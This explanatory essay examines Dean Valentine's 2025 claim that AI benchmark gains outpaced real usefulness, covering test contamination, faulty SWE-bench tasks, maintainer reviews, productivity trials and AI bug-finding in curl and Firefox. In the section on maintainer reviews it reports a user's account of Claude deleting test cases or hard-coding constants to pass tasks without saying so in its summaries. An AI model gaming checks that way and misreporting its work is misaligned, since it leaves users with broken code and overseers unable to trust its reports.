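# "Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit": benchmark scores and real usefulness

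## What the post claimed and what its author had seen

*On Recent AI Model Progress* (2025), by Dean Valentine, is an essay about the gap between AI models' test scores and their usefulness to people. Valentine co-founded ZeroPath, a startup whose software looks for security flaws in other companies' code. He published the essay on ZeroPath's blog on 24 March 2025. He then posted it on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed AI and its risks, under the username lc and the title "Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit".

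The tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, often the fraction of tasks a model gets right. AI companies usually announce a new model with a table of these scores. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says such scores help to rank models loosely and mark milestones. They are less reliable for measuring how much progress has happened, because the units are arbitrary. Nobody knows whether a step from 60% to 70% is as big as one from 70% to 80%, or what either is worth to a user.

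Valentine thought such steps had recently been worth very little. AI companies had reported repeated gains since about August 2024, but he considered them "not reflective of economic usefulness or generality". He accepted that models might have become more fun to talk to or better at controlled exams, but doubted that they had got much better at entirely new tasks or could take over a larger share of people's intellectual work.

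The essay was persuasive partly because of who wrote it. Romero (2025), in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit*, pointed out that a founder who builds on these models is hard to dismiss as a pessimist. However, while better models would improve ZeroPath's product, Valentine also wrote that slow progress was good news for someone trying to make money from models "while they're too stupid to solve the whole problem".

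### The job and the results

ZeroPath's four founders, who include former security engineers from Google and Tesla, started work in June 2024. According to ZeroPath's launch page, the product scans a customer's source code, writes patches for the flaws it finds and submits them for review. Valentine hoped it would replace a good part of the work of human penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their software and report how they got in.

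Valentine named three things that make this hard for a language model. A real codebase is too large for the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the model has to choose which files to open and keep track of what it has learned. It also has to infer the application's security model, meaning the rules about who may do what. Then it has to understand the code deeply enough to find where those rules break. Imagine a payroll program in which any employee can fetch any payslip by typing its number. Every line of the code may work as written. This is a flaw only because employees should not see each other's pay, and that rule may be in a distant file or not written down anywhere.

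Valentine knew of essentially no public benchmark for this kind of work. In existing security tests, models either answered questions about isolated blocks of code or received an explicit description of a challenge and access to a web application of under a thousand lines. So he used ZeroPath's own experience to check whether models were improving outside the narrow kinds of programming that public tests cover.

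At first, newer models clearly improved ZeroPath's software. Parts of it ran on GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in mid-2024. When the team switched to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, results on ZeroPath's internal benchmark rose so much that it began to saturate, meaning scores were too close to the practical maximum to separate good models from better ones. The tool made fewer basic mistakes, and it described flaws and estimated their severity better. The new model also seemed to understand the intent behind prompts better, even when they were incomplete.

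Anthropic's October 2024 update of the same model, which users nicknamed 3.6, then brought only a minor improvement, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, brought an even smaller one. OpenAI's reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering, made no significant difference to the internal benchmark or to how well ZeroPath's developers could find new bugs. Meanwhile, published scores kept rising, including those on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software.

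Valentine hesitated to publish this because it might have reflected badly on his team, which could have designed ZeroPath's software in a way that wasted the better models. He changed his mind after talking to other founders from Y Combinator, the startup accelerator, who were building AI products in other industries. Most of them told the same story: a new model came out with good benchmark scores, but its performance on their own work was mediocre. He doesn't say how many of these conversations he had, and founders trading complaints are not a random sample, but their accounts make it less likely that the whole effect came from a quirk of ZeroPath's code.

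Formal testing also provided some support. METR is a nonprofit that specialises in testing how well models can work on their own. Its *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) used such tests to compare two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The reasoning model, R1, did only marginally better than the non-reasoning V3, and on general tasks it performed about as well as the best models of September 2024. This comparison is in one way cleaner than ZeroPath's, because DeepSeek built both models on the same base, so most of the difference between them comes from the training in reasoning.

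### Three explanations

Valentine's first suspicion was that the AI companies cheat on benchmarks. He describes their founders as believing they are competing for control of the entire future, and high scores attract investors and talented staff. He knew of nobody who had been sued or convicted for training a model on a test's answers and then announcing the score, and a company that did so could still claim, in a very narrow sense, that its model "really does achieve" that score.

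His first draft went on to say that cheating could not explain all the gains, because some benchmarks keep their questions private. He cut that sentence because, of the benchmarks that OpenAI and Anthropic had published alongside releases, the only one he could think of without a public test set was the ARC-AGI prize, a contest built on visual puzzles. Models had improved on the private SEAL leaderboards, but most of the top-ranked ones were tested after the benchmarks came out. On the two SEAL tests without that problem, both about using software tools, gains over eight months looked oddly small.

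In the end Valentine guessed that cheating was "true in part but not in whole". He would almost have preferred it to be the whole answer. Fraud is a problem with people, and it would mean that the tests themselves still work. (Contamination, the leak of benchmark questions or answers into training data, can also happen without anyone intending it.)

His second explanation, which involves no bad faith, is that the benchmarks do not track usefulness. He compares them with human IQ tests. If all you know about a stranger is a score of 160 on Raven's progressive matrices, a test made of visual patterns, you can reasonably expect higher earnings than average, better health and a lower chance of prison. You can expect this because people don't train for the test, and because the human ability to complete patterns on paper evolved as a by-product of tracking animals, growing crops and fighting wars,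 so it goes along with many other skills.

AI developers can watch a benchmark while they build a model and choose data and methods that raise its score, but this does not guarantee that the model's other skills improve. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. In Valentine's view, the format of the tests makes the problem worse. Nearly all of them resemble exams, with self-contained puzzles that a model can read and solve within a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Because success does not depend on recalling something from half an hour earlier, Valentine planned to pay more attention to long tasks such as Claude's attempts to play a Pokémon game.

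ZeroPath had already run into a version of this problem in its own field. Its *Towards Actual SAST Benchmarks* (2024) criticized a public benchmark from XBOW, another security startup. (SAST, static application security testing, means looking for flaws by reading code without running it.) The benchmark consisted of 104 toy applications, each with at least one planted flaw, and the ZeroPath team kept finding hints that real software rarely contains. One challenge's description named the type of attack. Another challenge had a web page titled "SSRF Demo", and a third had "IDOR Eats" on every page, both named after the flaws they contained.

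XBOW's scoring also counted only successful attacks, so a tool lost nothing by reporting false positives, which are flaws that are not real or that nobody can exploit. In practice, false positives are the main trouble with security scanners. ZeroPath compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. In a made-up example, a large codebase has 10,000 suspicious-looking places, of which 10 are real flaws. A tool that correctly dismisses 99% of the harmless places would still report about 100 of them. Even if it also caught all 10 real flaws, only about one report in eleven would describe a real flaw.

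The third explanation, which starts from those wasted reports, is that the models may be smart enough but don't do what people ask. Security engineers at large companies already know of more problems than they can fix, so they want alerts only about software that is actually running and, ideally, that an attacker can reach from the internet. ZeroPath wrote this into its instructions, but the models followed them only sporadically. When the team told a model to inspect some code, the output tended to read like a reply to a developer chatting with ChatGPT, full of near misses and remarks on untidy style. One recurring case involved SQL, the language of database queries. Inserting a piece of text into a query is dangerous only if an outsider controls the text. Nearly every public model flagged harmless cases as dangerous, even when the prompt fully described the customer's circumstances.

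The outputs labeled these findings "potential" problems, which Valentine took as a sign that the models had not simply misunderstood. He guessed that training had rewarded them for sounding smart in live conversation, where pointing out a possible problem impresses people more than confirming that the code is fine. The spurious warnings are a minor nuisance in a chat, but they pile up in a product that feeds one model's output into the next step. He thought more intelligence might fix the problem or might just make it harder to notice.

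This seems incomplete as an account of *stalled* progress. A bad habit explains why models disappoint, but it explains why newer ones disappoint about as much as older ones only if the habit got no better while test scores rose. Valentine's own experience slightly supports that reading, since the one big improvement he saw came with a better grasp of what the prompts meant. But nobody in the LessWrong discussion had measured the habit, and one reader who recognised it asked for proper tests.

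Reports varied widely on how hard the problem was to fix. A founder in an unrelated business could not get a customer-facing assistant to admit ignorance, and was considering winding down the project after spending heavily on it. Another reader had good results from telling models to "give up" under certain conditions. Someone else told the model to list every mistake, then review the list and decide which ones to mention. Where a line of prompting is enough, the problem looks more like a matter of elicitation (the prompting and tooling needed to get a model's best performance on a task) than a deep defect.

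### How much the evidence can carry

Valentine published no scores for any of the models he compared. The closest figures come from a comparison of scanners that ZeroPath ran on its own modified copy of the XBOW benchmark. ZeroPath had removed many of the hints and added patched versions of the programs to measure false alarms. On 31 tests of conventional flaws, its scanner caught 80% and raised false alarms on 25% of the patched versions. Semgrep, which caught the most flaws of the three rival scanners, caught 57% and raised false alarms on 45%. On eight tests of business logic flaws, the category that includes the payslip flaw, ZeroPath caught seven and Semgrep caught one.

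These figures are evidence about scanners, but they can't show whether Claude 3.7 beat its predecessor, because ZeroPath did not vary the model. The test is also so small that one extra success among its eight items raises the score by 12.5 percentage points.

One LessWrong reader asked what percentages the models had scored on the internal benchmark. The reader compared it to MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice exam on which anybody could report trivial gains since GPT-4, because it can't distinguish between models once they score somewhere in the high 80s. Valentine's account adds to this worry, because he says the internal benchmark had started to saturate with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before any of the disappointing models came out. In the essay, he does not mention whether ZeroPath made the benchmark harder afterwards.

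Errors in a test's answer key can keep even a perfect model well below 100%. In an invented example, a private benchmark has 100 code samples, and its answer key is wrong on 12 of them, calling safe code flawed or flawed code safe. On those 12, a model earns a point only by making a mistake. A model that judges any given sample correctly with probability *p* therefore scores 88*p* + 12(1 − *p*) on average. A model with *p* = 0.90 gets about 80 points. One with *p* = 0.98 makes a fifth as many real mistakes but gets only about 86, and a perfect model gets 88. Luck alone typically moves a score near 80 by about four points on a test of this size, so the team could easily mistake a fivefold drop in errors for a minor improvement.

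Saturation can't be the whole explanation, however. Valentine also reported that the new models did not help his developers find new bugs, which is not a score with a ceiling. He also says that regular engineering had improved the scanner a lot since August, so it had room to improve, but the new models were not improving it.

But that engineering, though sensible for a business, makes it hard to find out what a new model can do. ZeroPath's product is a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, prompts and memory so that it can act over many steps. A team that spends months tuning a scaffold tunes it to the models it has at the time. A new model put into the same scaffold is then compared with an old one that has, as the reader who asked about percentages put it, an "unnaturally high baseline".

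Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought the findings were real but much narrower than the title. He summarised them as showing that reasoning models had not helped on one application, for which Claude 3.5 or 3.6 was still the best choice. This did not surprise him. He considered OpenAI's o1 "quite a bad agent" without specialised scaffolding and marginal even with it. The smaller o3-mini was generally a worse agent than o1, and OpenAI had not yet released the full o3. He said Anthropic's models were better at realistic coding and at tasks with many steps, and that the benchmarks mostly reflected this. This last point is the strongest objection to Valentine's thesis. If o1 already scored below Claude on tests of multi-step work, then some benchmarks were consistent with what ZeroPath saw, and the mistake was to expect scores in mathematics and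 short puzzles to carry over to that kind of work.

METR's tests of OpenAI's first reasoning models fit Greenblatt's picture, with a complication. o1-preview and o1-mini did not outperform the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what they could do. A little work on the scaffold had brought substantial gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. A company that tried o1 in its existing product for a week might well have seen no benefit and missed much of what the model could do.

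A second practitioner in application security had almost the same experience. Only the Claude releases had helped this person's team, although the team considered 3.7 a big release and Valentine saw only a bump. The team was undecided about OpenAI's reasoning models. They seemed to need different prompting, which the team had not yet seriously worked on, so either the models or the team's prompting could have been weak.

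The same practitioner had found a way to screen reports of "potential" flaws. The team required each report to name a file and line and supply an input that would trigger the flaw, then ran the program with a tool that records which lines execute. If execution never reached the named line, the report failed. Reaching the line does not prove that a flaw exists there, but the result does not depend on how confident the report sounds.

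Valentine answered several of these points during the spring. He edited the post because, he said, the original wording had exaggerated the team's difficulties with the newer models. The first version credited only 3.6 with any improvement. He now wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better, though underwhelming, and by then ZeroPath used it for most of its work. He called o3-mini and OpenAI's other recent reasoning models "strictly worse than 3.6" in that role.

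Another reader asked whether ZeroPath's results would level off or reach a professional standard. Valentine replied that they were levelling off below that standard, both for the product as a whole and for the separate steps of its analysis, though he later revised this judgement for newer models. He based it on seeing errors he would not expect from a professional. He had not hired penetration testers to do the same tasks. The scanner did beat people on breadth, but he attributed that to running many copies at once.

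He had not tried GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at the time, because it cost too much to deploy even for small parts of the product. One reader thought this was a missed opportunity, since a single run on the existing benchmark would have cost perhaps a few hundred dollars. GPT-4.5 was very large but did not use a long chain of thought, so the result would have hinted at whether ZeroPath's problem was a lack of knowledge or of reasoning.

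## Whether benchmark gains are real: leaked answers, tuning and coding tests

A model's score can rise faster than its usefulness because of cheating, accidental contamination or tuning towards the test. This can also happen when the model really has become much better at the tasks in the test, but those tasks are only a small part of anyone's job.

Testing models on unpublished questions helps to tell these apart. A model that has only memorised answers loses its advantage on questions that were never online. Tuning is harder to catch this way, because practice on one set of puzzles can help with new puzzles of the same type. A model with a real but narrow skill passes the check completely, and its limits appear only when someone tries it on different work.

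### What Kagi's private questions show

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered Valentine's suspicion of cheating with results from Kagi, a subscription search engine that runs its own tests of language models. Kagi sells tools built on other companies' models, so it has no obvious reason to favor one developer. It says its questions are not online. Some are trick questions, such as one that asks for the capital of Finland but tells the model to answer "Oslo" if the name begins with H.

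In late February 2025, GPT-4.5, the model ZeroPath had not tried, led the non-reasoning models with 69.35%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53.23%, GPT-4o 48.39%, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43.55%. These percentages fit a set of 62 questions, with 43, 33, 30 and 27 correct answers. (Gemini 2.0 Pro's 60.78% doesn't fit 62 questions but does fit 31 out of 51, so Kagi may not have asked every model the same ones.)

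GPT-4.5 therefore answered 16 more questions correctly than the older Claude. If two models were equally good and luck affected each answer separately, a gap that large would appear in about one comparison in 200. GPT-4.5 also beat GPT-4o, from the same company, by 13. But Claude 3.7 beat its predecessor by 6, and equally good models would differ by at least that much roughly three times in ten. So Kagi's test supports a real gain for GPT-4.5, but it doesn't show whether the Claude upgrade that underwhelmed Valentine was an improvement.

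One reader objected that Kagi has to send its questions to AI companies to run the test, and the companies may train on what customers send them. Byrnes replied that the companies would receive the questions without the answers, and that they can afford to have people look at only a tiny fraction of such data. This seems right, and it makes cheating a poor explanation for a 16-question lead. The lead is still weak evidence of usefulness, because Kagi's questions are as short and self-contained as the exams Valentine complained about. Byrnes preferred the explanation that benchmarks fail to track usefulness.

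A Google DeepMind employee explained in the same discussion how answers leak unintentionally. Papers and blog posts sometimes quote test questions without marking them, and a company's filters can miss them. In 2024, the employee had looked into an allegation that a model had seen test data. The allegation was based on a canary string, which is unique text that test makers put in their files so that developers can find and remove them. After reading the company's documents and talking to the lead engineer, the employee was confident that Google DeepMind tries hard to keep tests out of its training data.

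The employee was less reassuring about tuning, saying that Google DeepMind does "hill climb on notable benchmarks", meaning it tunes its models towards them. The employee thought this had probably caused some overfitting, especially to LMSys, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. The employee also thought that benchmarks used to predict usefulness reasonably well but mostly no longer did, except for tests in which models act over many steps. The admission about tuning is more convincing than the denial of cheating, which any employee might make, because the admission doesn't help the company.

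Someone who ran evaluations of o3 at OpenAI thought Valentine was saying "bullshit" when he meant "narrow". The evaluator found the evidence for large gains since GPT-4o overwhelming in mathematics and tightly defined programming, and pointed to recent contest problems, which are much less likely to have leaked. The public evidence was weaker for broader, fuzzier tasks, and the evaluator left open how far the narrow gains would carry over to them. "Narrow" describes what the thread established better than "bullshit" does, but much of Valentine's concern remains, since a model can be good at contest mathematics without being good at finding flaws in a customer's code.

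### How SWE-bench Verified works

SWE-bench, the programming test that Valentine mentioned, looks much more like a job. Researchers released it in 2023, with tasks taken from the history of open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each task begins with an issue, such as a bug report, that people have already resolved. The model gets the issue's text and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code.

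Hidden tests grade the patch. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the patch fixes the issue. Others already pass and should still pass afterwards, which checks that the patch has not broken something else. If a calendar program crashes on 29 February, for example, one test might open that date while many others check that ordinary dates still work. The model earns the point only if every test passes.

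Real issues are often vague, and the tests that programmers wrote for their own fix may require things that aren't in the issue. OpenAI therefore worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers checking each one, and published the 500 best in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. The source material was still narrow. The original 2,294 tasks came from 12 repositories, and more than half came from just two, with 850 from the web framework Django and 386 from the mathematics library SymPy (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*).

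A commenter who builds a coding agent wrote that much of the gain on this test came from models using tools to find the relevant code, a skill that Anthropic had trained into Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the commenter compared models on the same fixed material, the newer ones were only somewhat smarter. This could explain why ZeroPath saw little benefit while scores rose, if its scaffold already chose most of what the model read.

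### Why OpenAI gave up on the test

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. According to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test explained the slow progress. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

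Many of these faults caused correct patches to fail. One issue asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a function expects. The tests tried to load a function named get_annotation, but that name appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Another task described one bug in a SymPy function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs.

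About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test, are faulty. If nobody could pass them honestly, a perfect programmer would score at most about 84%, barely above what the best model had already scored. The true maximum could be lower, because OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for o3, or higher, because some of the faulty problems may be possible to pass honestly.

But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one Django task, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the issue did not explicitly specify. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

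OpenAI then searched for leaks more systematically by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out memorized material. All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Gemini did this for one task when given only its ID. Because the repositories are public and developers train on public code, this is good evidence of contamination but not of cheating.

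OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software development. This supports Valentine's distrust, but the conclusion came about a year later. OpenAI thought the test had given a strong signal when it was new, and in March 2025 scores were still well below the ceiling. OpenAI also did not estimate how many points came from memorized answers, so the audit can't show how much of any particular gain was fake.

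OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a test with longer tasks, as a replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 and explained why in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Engineers who reviewed suspicious tasks judged 249 of them broken, which leaves 482 sound ones. The top model passed about 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 that the engineers considered broken.

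For about 69 of the broken tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Even if the model passed all of these, it also passed at least 36 tasks with other faults, such as tests that demand unstated details. It may have passed some of these by guessing well or from memory, or the reviewers may have been too strict. Some models had also been copying fixes from the projects' records of past changes, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro for that reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

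### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

Even with no leaks and no faulty tasks, hidden tests check only what they happen to run. The maintainers of a project, who decide which changes go into it, also care whether other people can read the code and whether it follows the project's conventions. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects. (PRs are pull requests, or proposed changes, and merging one means accepting it into the project.)

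The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the patches had passed the hidden tests. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so even good patches often fail a strict review. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%.

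After the correction, acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below the scores from the hidden tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. They often objected to code quality, but some patches broke other parts of the program or did not properly fix the issue.

One of METR's comparisons, between the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, covers the period Valentine wrote about. The pass rate rose a lot, but so did the number of patches that passed the hidden tests but, in the maintainers' judgement, didn't resolve the issue. One user in the LessWrong thread had a similar complaint, that Claude, probably version 3.7, kept cheating at programming tasks, for example by deleting test cases or replacing a function with a constant, and never mentioned it in its summaries. Such a model could score much higher on a benchmark while being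 only slightly more useful to customers.

Valentine's claim was about progress, though, and a constant gap between scores and usefulness would not slow progress. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) calls the gap a "messiness tax" and suggests that it may be a constant factor, so that real-world ability grows in step with measured ability from a lower starting point. METR's data are slight evidence against this. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that had been the best available at release. That estimate is too uncertain to show whether the gap is growing.

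METR also did not treat the gap as a fixed limit on ability. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better prompting would probably fix many of the style complaints.

### Whether the tools save time

Whether a patch passes every test or needs revision does not determine whether it saves time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI saves developers time, using a randomised trial at METR. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, the same family of models that ZeroPath used.

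Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

That mistake is a problem for both sides of the debate over Valentine's essay. Much of their evidence was people reporting how helpful the models felt, and here experienced programmers were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. The trial shows that models can score high on benchmarks and still slow people down in real work. But it did not compare older models with newer ones, so it measured how useful AI was, not whether it was improving. The developers also knew their large, demanding projects unusually well, which left less for an assistant to contribute.

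METR (2026) ran a second trial starting in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Neither result rules out zero effect. METR also doubted the figures because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

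Leaving out such jobs hides the biggest savings, so METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. It believes AI tools were speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much more. The refusals suggest the tools had become more valuable to programmers, although the first trial gives reason not to trust their impressions too much. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

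Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied a much larger group, more than 100,000 GitHub developers, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer took the increase to 140%, and agents that work alone took it to 180%.

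The gains were much smaller later in the development process. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, while the number of releases (finished versions for people to use) rose by only 30%. In four large app stores, the researchers found more new apps overall but no increase in the use of new apps during their first three months.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model, in which someone still has to review the code and prepare the release, however quickly AI writes it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For example, if code *X* and human effort *H* have equal weight and both start at 1, output is (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3), which also starts at 1. With human effort unchanged, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only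 26%.

Disappointing products are weak evidence that the models have stopped improving, because a large improvement in writing code can nearly disappear before it reaches a customer. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects on developers' activity tracked the launches of major models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that new models brought only better scores. However, their data are observational, and they could judge software quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

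Ho and Denain (2025), in *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts*, written for the research group Epoch AI, suggest that test makers spent years on short puzzles rather than finished work because researchers underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2016, people working on language models tended not to imagine them doing economically useful tasks, so they may have deliberately built cheap, simple stand-ins for real work. Realistic tests are also expensive. A computer can run hidden tests on thousands of patches, but METR had to pay maintainers by the hour to read a few hundred.

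Newer tests come closer to real work but still simplify it. OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks from 44 occupations that take professionals about a day each. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* points out that these tasks are self-contained and don't require the model to navigate a messy environment. Valentine had named navigating such an environment as a hard part of ZeroPath's work.

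## How AI vulnerability finding has changed since the post

In mid-2025, an AI system took first place in a ranking on HackerOne, a platform where companies reward outsiders for reporting security flaws. XBOW, the startup whose benchmark ZeroPath had criticised, built the system and described it as a fully autonomous penetration tester. A LessWrong reader shared the news in the discussion of Valentine's essay. The essay had made the reader doubt the news immediately.

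Valentine called the announcement a "quintessential example" of what he meant. He said the ranking measured upvotes rather than earnings, and that XBOW had sent almost all its reports to programmes that paid nothing, where it had little competition. He was criticising a competitor, but if he was right about the programmes, XBOW had mainly shown that its system could find flaws few others were looking for. A harder test would use software that experts had already searched, and ZeroPath's own product was tested that way within months.

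### ZeroPath and curl

curl is a free program that moves data across networks. It runs in phones, cars and game consoles, and its source code contains more words than *War and Peace*. Its maintainers constantly check it with strict compilers, several code analysers and a fuzzer, a tool that throws huge numbers of random inputs at a program to see what breaks. They fix every problem these tools report. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg had also complained publicly about "AI slop", the worthless reports that people generate with chatbots and send to projects like his.

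In September 2025, Joshua Rogers, a security researcher at a cryptocurrency firm, started sending fixes to curl for flaws he had found with free trials of AI scanners. After about 15 reports on unrelated parts of the code, Stenberg asked where they came from and then for the raw results.

Stenberg (2025) reports in *A new breed of analyzers* that the first list contained over 200 possible problems and led to about 50 separate fixes. The rest included some false positives and many points that the maintainers disagreed with or thought too minor to fix. Rogers followed with lists of 47 and 158 more. Stanislav Fort of Aisle, another company with an AI scanner, contributed about 20, for a total of more than 400. The maintainers were still working through them when Stenberg wrote.

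Very few of these were security flaws. Interviewing Rogers on his *Open Source Security* podcast, Josh Bressers read out a post in which Stenberg said the first list might contain "one or two". Rogers had earlier reported a real weakness in curl's support for an old login system, but the surrounding code was so broken that no attacker could have reached the weakness, and curl's developers deleted the feature. Most of the other problems were mixed-up variables, small memory leaks and similar mistakes. Stenberg said curl's developers normally fix several hundred bugs per release, and he considered the tools more an evolution than a revolution.

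ZeroPath (2025) gave a higher count in *How ZeroPath's AI Code Scanner Won Over the curl Project*, reporting nearly 170 fixes by 21 October. Rogers, in *Retrospective*, put the number at around 150 and rising, and credited ZeroPath with about 98% of the bugs. He also reported Stenberg's estimate that about 20% of ZeroPath's reports were false positives. The other 80% weren't necessarily worth fixing, since only about a quarter of the first list led to a change in the code.

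Older analysers mostly check code against a fixed list of known mistakes, and many have to build the program first. Curl runs on over 100 operating systems and supports many optional libraries, so no single build includes all its code. ZeroPath's scanner reads the source directly, including parts that hardly any other tool had examined. Stenberg thought this was one of the main reasons it found so much.

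The scanner also checks whether the code does what its developers intended. In one place, a comment described part of a function's input as optional, but the function could crash without it. In another, curl broke a rule from the published standard for TFTP, an old way of transferring files. Rogers compares older analysers to spell-checkers and the new ones to grammar checkers, which use context to decide whether something is a mistake. An outdated comment may mislead the scanner, though.

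ZeroPath claimed that traditional scanners would never have detected any of the flaws it listed, because they were logic errors. This is hard to reconcile with Stenberg's view that most of the reports resembled what code analysers typically find. Some of ZeroPath's success probably came from reading neglected code, which takes patience more than insight.

Even so, the curl scans address part of Valentine's complaint, because they covered a large, real codebase. But curl's rules were unusually easy to find, since curl implements public standards that a model has probably seen in training. A company's rule about who may open which payslip isn't in any public standard. Rogers came across this kind of problem when he scanned Squid, a program that fetches web pages on behalf of its users. The scan found about 200 valid bugs, but it also mistook Squid's intended use for a flaw, warning that someone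 could use it to reach other websites.

ZeroPath did not say which models its scanner had used on curl, so the result may owe as much to engineering as to better models. Valentine himself soon credited the models. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*), a reader asked Valentine whether his experience had changed. The reply was "Completely different", and it called the flaws "we're finding with the most recent codex models" crazy. (Codex is OpenAI's line of programming tools and models.) Valentine evidently wrote the reply, since the question was about his experience and the "we" fits ZeroPath.

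Neither his old verdict nor his new one came with scores, which weakens both. He also had a product to sell. But anyone who trusted the essay because its author used these models every day should give the reversal similar weight.

### What newer models have found

In late spring 2025, researchers at UC Berkeley used GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that had underwhelmed Valentine, to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source projects. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, cites this as a sign that later gains continued an existing trend. Steady progress could still have felt sudden to Valentine, because a scanner is of little use to a customer until enough of its reports are worth reading.

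In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found over 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. The model needed "little to no prompting", according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Anthropic gave it tools such as debuggers but no scaffold made for the task (The Hacker News, 2026). According to Anthropic's description, quoted in Schneier's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (2026), the model read earlier fixes and looked for similar mistakes that nobody had corrected. Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for decades, in projects that fuzzers had tested for years.

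A total like 500 is hard to judge, since a company can search as many projects as it likes and add up the successes. Anthropic's work on Firefox is more informative. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) first had Opus 4.6 look for known flaws in old versions of the browser. It found many, but the team worried that some of the answers were in its training data. So they had it search the current version for new flaws, which could not have been in that data.

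Over two weeks they scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports, 22 of which turned out to be vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as it had fixed in all of 2025. The other 90 reports may still have been valid, because Mozilla had asked for everything that crashed the browser, whether or not the crash mattered for security.

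Anthropic's later model, Claude Mythos Preview, seemed so good at finding flaws that in April 2026 the company gave it only to selected organisations. One release of Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found, according to *Firefox: The zero-days are numbered*, a notice on the news site LWN. That is about twelve times as many as Opus 4.6 found, but the Mythos search may have covered more code or cost more, so the ratio can't measure how much better the model was.

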